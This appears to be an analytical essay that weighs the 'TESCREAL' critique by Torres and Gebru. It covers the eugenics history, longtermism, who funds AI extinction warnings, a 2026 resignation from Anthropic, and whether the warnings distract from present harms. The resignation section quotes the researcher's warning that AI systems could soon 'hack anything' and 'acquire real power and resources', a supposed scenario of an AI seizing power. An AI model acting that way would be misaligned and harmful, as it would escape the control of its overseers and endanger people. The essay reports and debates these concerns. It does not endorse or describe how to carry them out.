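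| Accepts the Silicon Valley worldview (2026) | No | She doesn't want to create posthumans |

Gebru might still include her. At the 2023 event she said that the "REAL" part of the acronym (Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) need not be transhumanist, and that the movements share an urge to maximise some measure of value. Torres acknowledges that Gebru may not share the 2026 condition.

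Brennan's main complaint is that Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. Torres replies that they and Gebru have always called the movements distinct, and that some effective altruists aren't TESCREALists. That answers Brennan's example. But if a movement can belong to the bundle while many of its members do not, then being an effective altruist or signing the CAIS statement is weak evidence that someone wants a posthuman future, and Torres would have to show it person by person.

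Nobody seems to know how many people would pass the test. R.U. Sirius, a writer with long ties to transhumanism, wondered in his introduction to an interview with Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle, and said he would poll his readers on it. In the 2026 post, Torres says, without offering a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and that the view is so common that many don't bother with the name. One reader on LessWrong, also without a survey, guessed that the figure was 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, and under 20 per cent of employees at technology companies.

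The paper itself is more careful and acknowledges that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views or know how close they are to them. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of assumptions in discussions of AGI, includes Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

### Eugenics as ancestry and as belief

Torres concedes that people who consider "TESCREAL" a term of abuse are not entirely wrong, because Torres and Gebru introduced it to describe people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. Much of that accusation rests on the history of eugenics.

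Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. Governments later used force. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* recounts that California alone sterilised some 20,000 people. Torres and Gebru call this the first wave. Genetic engineering then raised the prospect of changing traits within a single generation, with parents choosing for their children or adults for themselves. Philosophers who defend such choices call them "liberal eugenics". Torres and Gebru count transhumanism as part of this second wave, and Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because it aims to move beyond the human species.

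Huxley connects the two waves. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in his 1957 essay he wrote that the human species could, if it wished, "transcend itself". So transhumanism does descend in part from eugenics. That ancestry is a good reason to examine what transhumanists believe now, but it doesn't establish what they believe. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, and calculating a correlation doesn't make a person a eugenicist. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics* notes that progressives across Europe and North America once saw eugenics as part of social reform, so other movements have the same ancestor.

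The evidence about more recent beliefs is mixed. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and then used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, after Torres came across the email. Torres says he apologised for the slur but did not retract the claim about race and intelligence. But Bostrom repudiated the whole email and said it had never represented his views, though he left the question of genetic differences between groups to others, which is strange in such an apology.

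Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists the possibility that less intellectually accomplished people will have more children, until we evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". This is an old eugenicist fear, and Bostrom took it seriously enough to include it. But after the lines Torres quotes, Bostrom adds that IQ scores have been rising, that parents may soon be able to choose their children's traits through genetic engineering, and that natural evolution is probably too slow for the problem to matter. The full passage shows that he was much less worried about who has children than the excerpt suggests, although his remark about genetic engineering is just what Torres means by liberal eugenics.

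A scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on members of the community is more awkward for effective altruism as an institution. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the system subtracted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low scores to work on poverty or climate change and high scores to work on AI. Torres and Gebru also cite longtermists who approvingly quote Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a scientific racist.

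All this supports a narrower charge than the one in the acronym, and none of it is evidence about whether AI might kill everyone. Some influential people in these movements have held or tolerated ugly views about race, and many more put great weight on intelligence as a measure of people. If "eugenics" means any deliberate improvement of human traits, transhumanism qualifies by definition. But the word horrifies people because of the coercion and racism, and Torres needs separate evidence to tie each movement to those. Torres does argue that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. David Manheim's EA Forum essay "Noticing the skulls" urged longtermists to treat this history as a warning and learn from it.

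### Whether longtermism licenses harm

Torres's other moral charge is that longtermists could justify almost anything. In Truthdig, Torres asks what would be ruled out if "the ends can sometimes justify the means" and the end is a paradise of astronomical value. Bostrom has written that, compared with humanity's whole potential, a "giant massacre for man" may be a small misstep for mankind. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that when judging actions we could often "simply ignore" their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

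Torres's main example of where this leads is Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement builds a large computing cluster, Yudkowsky writes, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He adds that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such training. Torres is right that Yudkowsky endorsed military strikes and was prepared to risk nuclear war. But Yudkowsky did not propose a nuclear attack, and he later clarified that he meant conventional strikes to enforce a treaty, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

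Torres attributes Yudkowsky's position to longtermism, and Yudkowsky's later remark about reaching the stars gives this reading some support. But his reason in the TIME article, which Torres also quotes, is that AI built under anything like present conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth". His argument concerns the deaths of people now alive, including children, and does not rely on trillions of digital descendants.

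Brennan adds that governments have traded nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945, and that NATO did so by helping Ukraine. The comparison shows that the reasoning is ordinary, but not that the danger from AI is great enough to justify the risk. Brennan also asks how Torres's own moratorium would work without some threat of force. That is a fair question for anyone who wants a worldwide ban, since a country could otherwise ignore it.

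On the general charge, Brennan says that many longtermists talk of "getting off the crazy train". They mean refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, because the reasoning is more likely to be wrong than the atrocity is to be justified. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people. Avital Balwit, replying to earlier essays by Torres, likewise objected that Torres had misread what longtermists believe.

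These replies are persuasive about how most longtermists behave, but they don't successfully defend the theory. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following its reasoning. If a view's followers have to stop reasoning at the right moment, there is some cause to worry about one who doesn't, particularly if that person is powerful.

### AGI and systems with a defined task

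The 2024 paper by Torres and DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, adds an engineering argument that the 2023 essay lacked. When a system has a defined task, such as finding tumours in scans, engineers know what to test, including the kinds of scan it will process, the errors that matter and how often it may make them. But AGI is supposed to do anything, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design appropriate tests for it because nobody can say what it should and should not be used for. They conclude that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

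Developers can reply that they test general systems for the uses they sell and for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. These tests help, but they miss the uses and dangers that nobody thought of, and the number of those grows with the system's abilities.

Huxley's membership in a eugenics society does not make the argument stronger. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose productive goals and separate hype from reality. Even Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that, if he were free to decide, he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, as long as it never learned to talk or plan.

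## Who paid for the warnings, and whether they distract from present harms

In Salon, Torres writes that "at least 90%" of CAIS's funding comes from the TESCREAL community. In the 15 June essay for Truthdig, Torres writes that Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, largely funded the Future of Life Institute, and that Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, was an early investor in DeepMind. The claims about Buterin and Tallinn are accurate. The figure for CAIS is plausible, but Torres gives no sums to support it, and public records don't include enough of them to calculate the percentage.

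### The donors

The largest donor to CAIS on record is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Most of the money it gives away comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, also gave money in the months before it collapsed.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | May to September 2022 | $6.5 million |
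| Open Philanthropy, general support | November 2022 | $5.16 million |
| Open Philanthropy, philosophy fellowship | 2023 | $1.43 million |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2023 | $4.03 million |

These payments come to about $17.1 million. If the community gave nothing else, Torres's figure of 90 per cent would be right as long as other donors gave no more than $1.9 million. It isn't clear how much they gave. CAIS's tax returns show its total income, but American charities can leave donors' names out of the published version. The FTX money is also awkward to count, because in October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt exchange asked the court for permission to demand records of the payments from CAIS.

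The percentage also depends on which of Torres's definitions of a TESCREAList applies. Moskovitz easily qualifies under the loosest, since his foundation has paid for much effective altruist and longtermist work. The Salon definition, someone who "accepts more than one" of the ideologies, requires evidence of what he believes, and the grants alone don't provide it. Open Philanthropy has also spent heavily on malaria and farm animal welfare, which someone who cared only about digital people in the far future would be unlikely to prioritize.

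Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute is much better documented. By the institute's account, he gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665.8 million in 2021. The coins were Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent him a huge quantity unasked. He gave a larger amount of the same coins to a fund for Covid relief in India. No other donor has given the institute nearly as much, though Elon Musk funded its first research grants with $10 million in 2015.

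Tallinn's investment in DeepMind is evidence about who funded the race to build AGI more than about who funded the warnings, and there are similar cases. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. So Torres was right that some of the same people have funded both warnings about AGI and companies trying to build it. The donors would say they wanted the builders to be careful, but a critic can fairly answer that they helped start the race they now warn about.

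### What follows from the money

Torres mentions the donors to support the claim that the "primary impetus" behind statements like CAIS's comes from a worldview in which *Homo sapiens* is dispensable. The grants show that people with effective altruist and longtermist sympathies thought the subject important, but not what the signatories had in mind. Hinton had just left Google and didn't need a grant from anyone, and neither did the company executives. Schneier's regrets about the word "extinction" show that he was not repeating a donor's message.

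Some signatories had links to longtermist funders. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $2.4 million to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal in 2017. But both men had established their careers long before these grants, and could have found other funders for almost anything they wanted to study.

Money has a clearer effect on who gets heard. "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (Ahmed et al., 2024), which First Monday published in the same month as the TESCREAL paper, describes an "AI safety epistemic community" whose members share moral convictions and a way of deciding what is true. It examines four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Each helps sustain the others. A student might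 find the subject on a forum, take the career advice, win a prize for an essay on it and end up at an AI company or in a government office, where their position would lend authority to what they told colleagues about extinction.

This is a more convincing account of influence than Torres's percentage, because it explains how a donor can change a debate without telling anybody what to say. Donors only have to pay for the forums, fellowships and prizes, and people who already agree will come forward. For example, Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. However, Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's culture and did not measure how much less anyone would have heard about extinction without the money.

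DAIR, Gebru's institute, opened with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was about 180 times as large. With a gap that size, it is hard to believe that both sides of this argument began with an equal chance of being heard.

Warnings that AI might kill everyone are true or false regardless of who funded them. Likewise, the fact that the Ford Foundation helped to pay for DAIR's research on bias is no reason to reject it. Funding matters most when readers have to take somebody's word for a claim. If a drug company pays for a trial, a reader who can't inspect the patients' records has good reason to worry about what the company left out. By contrast, anybody can look for errors in an argument about what a superintelligence would want, because all its steps are on the page.

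Funding matters more for the estimates that circulate with the argument than for the argument itself, because readers who can't check an estimate of 10 per cent have to trust the person making it. If donors support people who worry about AI and not people who don't, the public will hear more high estimates than a fair sample of experts would give. The 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers is a mild case. It came from AI Impacts, a small group with effective altruist funding, and 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied. The donors didn't choose anyone's answer, but they helped decide that the question would be asked. Torres would have had a stronger argument if they had used the funding to question the estimates rather than people's motives.

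### The money after 2023

Open Philanthropy, still one of the main funders of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it wanted to work with more donors than Moskovitz and Tuna. Tallinn's money has been important to the bluntest extinction warnings. When Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, offered to match the first $1.6 million. Buterin's gift still supports the Future of Life Institute, which published another open letter in October 2025, this one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public wants it.

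Opponents of strict AI laws now have a great deal of money too. Leading the Future, a political campaign group that opposes such laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic responded in February 2026 with $20 million for a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. If money from Andreessen, a self-declared TESCREAList, counts as the community's, then the community is funding both the warnings and the campaign against the laws that the people alarmed about AI want. In that case, readers can no longer infer a message's content from its "TESCREAL" funding.

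### The publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation

Torres returned to the subject of influence in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Tom's Hardware reported that he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they would soon have systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". The widely quoted estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade came from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, not from Coxon. Two weeks later Torres wrote that extinction risk had gone mainstream thanks to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people to publicise the resignation, and linked to a Wall Street Journal story.

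Some coordination did take place. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has no obvious reason to protect Coxon, since he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Journal before he posted. Lambert also guesses that Coxon told AI safety groups of his plan that morning and asked them to spread the word. A long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose catastrophe scenario Torres had dismissed as science fiction, came out on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert concludes that this was "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign, since nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely.

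Goertzel (2026) is harsher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he first took the story at face value. After following up details his son had found, he decided that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his views already formed. He thinks an effective altruist network then helped Coxon choose his moment and attract attention. This account supports Torres on the facts but makes the label "TESCREAL" harder to defend, because Goertzel is himself one of the "TESCREAL folks" and he denounces the publicity. He wrote the manifesto that Torres uses to define cosmism. "Effective altruists" would have been a more accurate name for the people he accuses.

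Even Goertzel says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and Lambert says that well-established researchers who know him vouch for his intentions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon also forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested, and he told the site that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is good evidence against the theory, popular among critics since 2023, that talk of extinction is a way of advertising how powerful a company's products are. It doesn't rule out an ideological motive, but people who sincerely believe that everyone might die would probably want publicity.

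Much the same networks were behind earlier warnings that reached far fewer people, so the reach of Coxon's post needs another explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that it had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that growing hostility to data centres had prepared the audience, and that an "availability cascade" then took over, in which people find a belief more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, pointed out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Neither the size of the audience nor a few messages in group chats is evidence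 of whether Coxon was right.

### CAIS against Anthropic

Two months later, on 18 November 2026, CAIS published a statement criticising Anthropic, one of the companies whose leaders had helped make CAIS's 2023 statement famous. The new statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and some accelerationists. CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

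On a simple reading of Torres's argument about funders, this shouldn't have happened. Moskovitz, the largest known donor to CAIS, had been an early investor in Anthropic. Torres could reply, perhaps rightly, that factions of one movement often fight bitterly, as churches do, and that both sides may still hope for a posthuman future. But a group's donors have turned out to be a poor guide to what it will say about an AI company.

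### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Critics had complained before the June essays that warnings of extinction distract people from what AI companies are already doing. On the day CAIS published its statement, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why companies kept releasing a technology they said frightened them, and quoted a mocking tweet about "the AI bros" by the linguist Emily Bender. Bender has called talk of AI doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers.

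In the 30 June essay for Truthdig, Torres again argues that news coverage of extinction draws attention away from present harms, especially those that affect marginalised people. Torres gives OpenAI as an example. The company built its models on what Torres calls "massive amounts of intellectual property theft". It also hired a firm that paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which left some of them traumatised.

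In the 15 June essay, Torres suggests why believers might not mind if the warnings distract from present harms. Bostrom once described catastrophes that leave humanity's long-term future intact as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". After his racist email came to light in 2023, he complained on his website of "bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important. Torres comments that everything else looks trivial to people who think they are saving the world. The quotations are good evidence about Bostrom but little evidence of whether newspaper readers who hear about extinction stop caring about Kenyan workers, which researchers can test.

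Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings distract from present harms in "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms", published in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All participants then said how much various risks worried them.

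The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. If extinction talk affected the public as Torres describes, an experiment of this size should have shown some sign of it.

A survey can't settle the whole charge, though. Reading a few headlines is not like living through three years of them. More importantly, a participant can give every risk on the list a high score, whereas a legislature has limited hours for hearings, an editor has one front page, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups. Distraction would do the most damage in these decisions, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't study.

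Outside the laboratory, the evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms is mixed. When the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and concentrated on the most advanced models, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and academics signed a letter complaining that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Unlike worry, a summit's agenda and guest list are limited, so this is about as clear a case of crowding out as the critics have. But in the same week ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on the kinds of harm that Torres and Gebru care about. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. Nobody knows what the two governments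 or the foundations would have done if CAIS had not published its one-sentence statement.

Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) take up the reasoning behind the charge in "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk". They thought that critics had mostly made such arguments in the popular press, where nobody had to set out the steps, so they reconstructed three of them, including what they call the Distraction Argument. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. As with any argument, the reader can check the steps.)

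Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if it uses up attention or money that would otherwise have gone to them, and only if they deserve it more. Whether they do depends partly on how likely extinction is. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, moving some attention away from copyright would be sensible. If the chance is close to zero, almost any attention to extinction is too much. Torres had already argued that the apocalypse is implausible, so they are entitled to call the warnings a distraction, but that charge is not a further reason to think the apocalypse implausible.

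Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, answered the critics on the day the statement came out. He listed systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the risks that need attention, and wrote that societies can manage several at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He added that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to care only about them. This fits the experiments well as a description of what people can worry about, but it is less convincing about budgets and agendas. His own organisation had named extinction in the statement and left the other harms to the preamble.

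In 2026 the two kinds of concern may have helped each other. Lichtenberg notes that opinion polls turned against data centres in February and March, and that by the time Coxon resigned, 77 per cent of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. On this account, people already angry about their bills were more willing to listen to someone who said that AI might kill them. Lichtenberg has no experiment to back this up, but if it is right, the two concerns did not compete as the critics in 2023 had expected.
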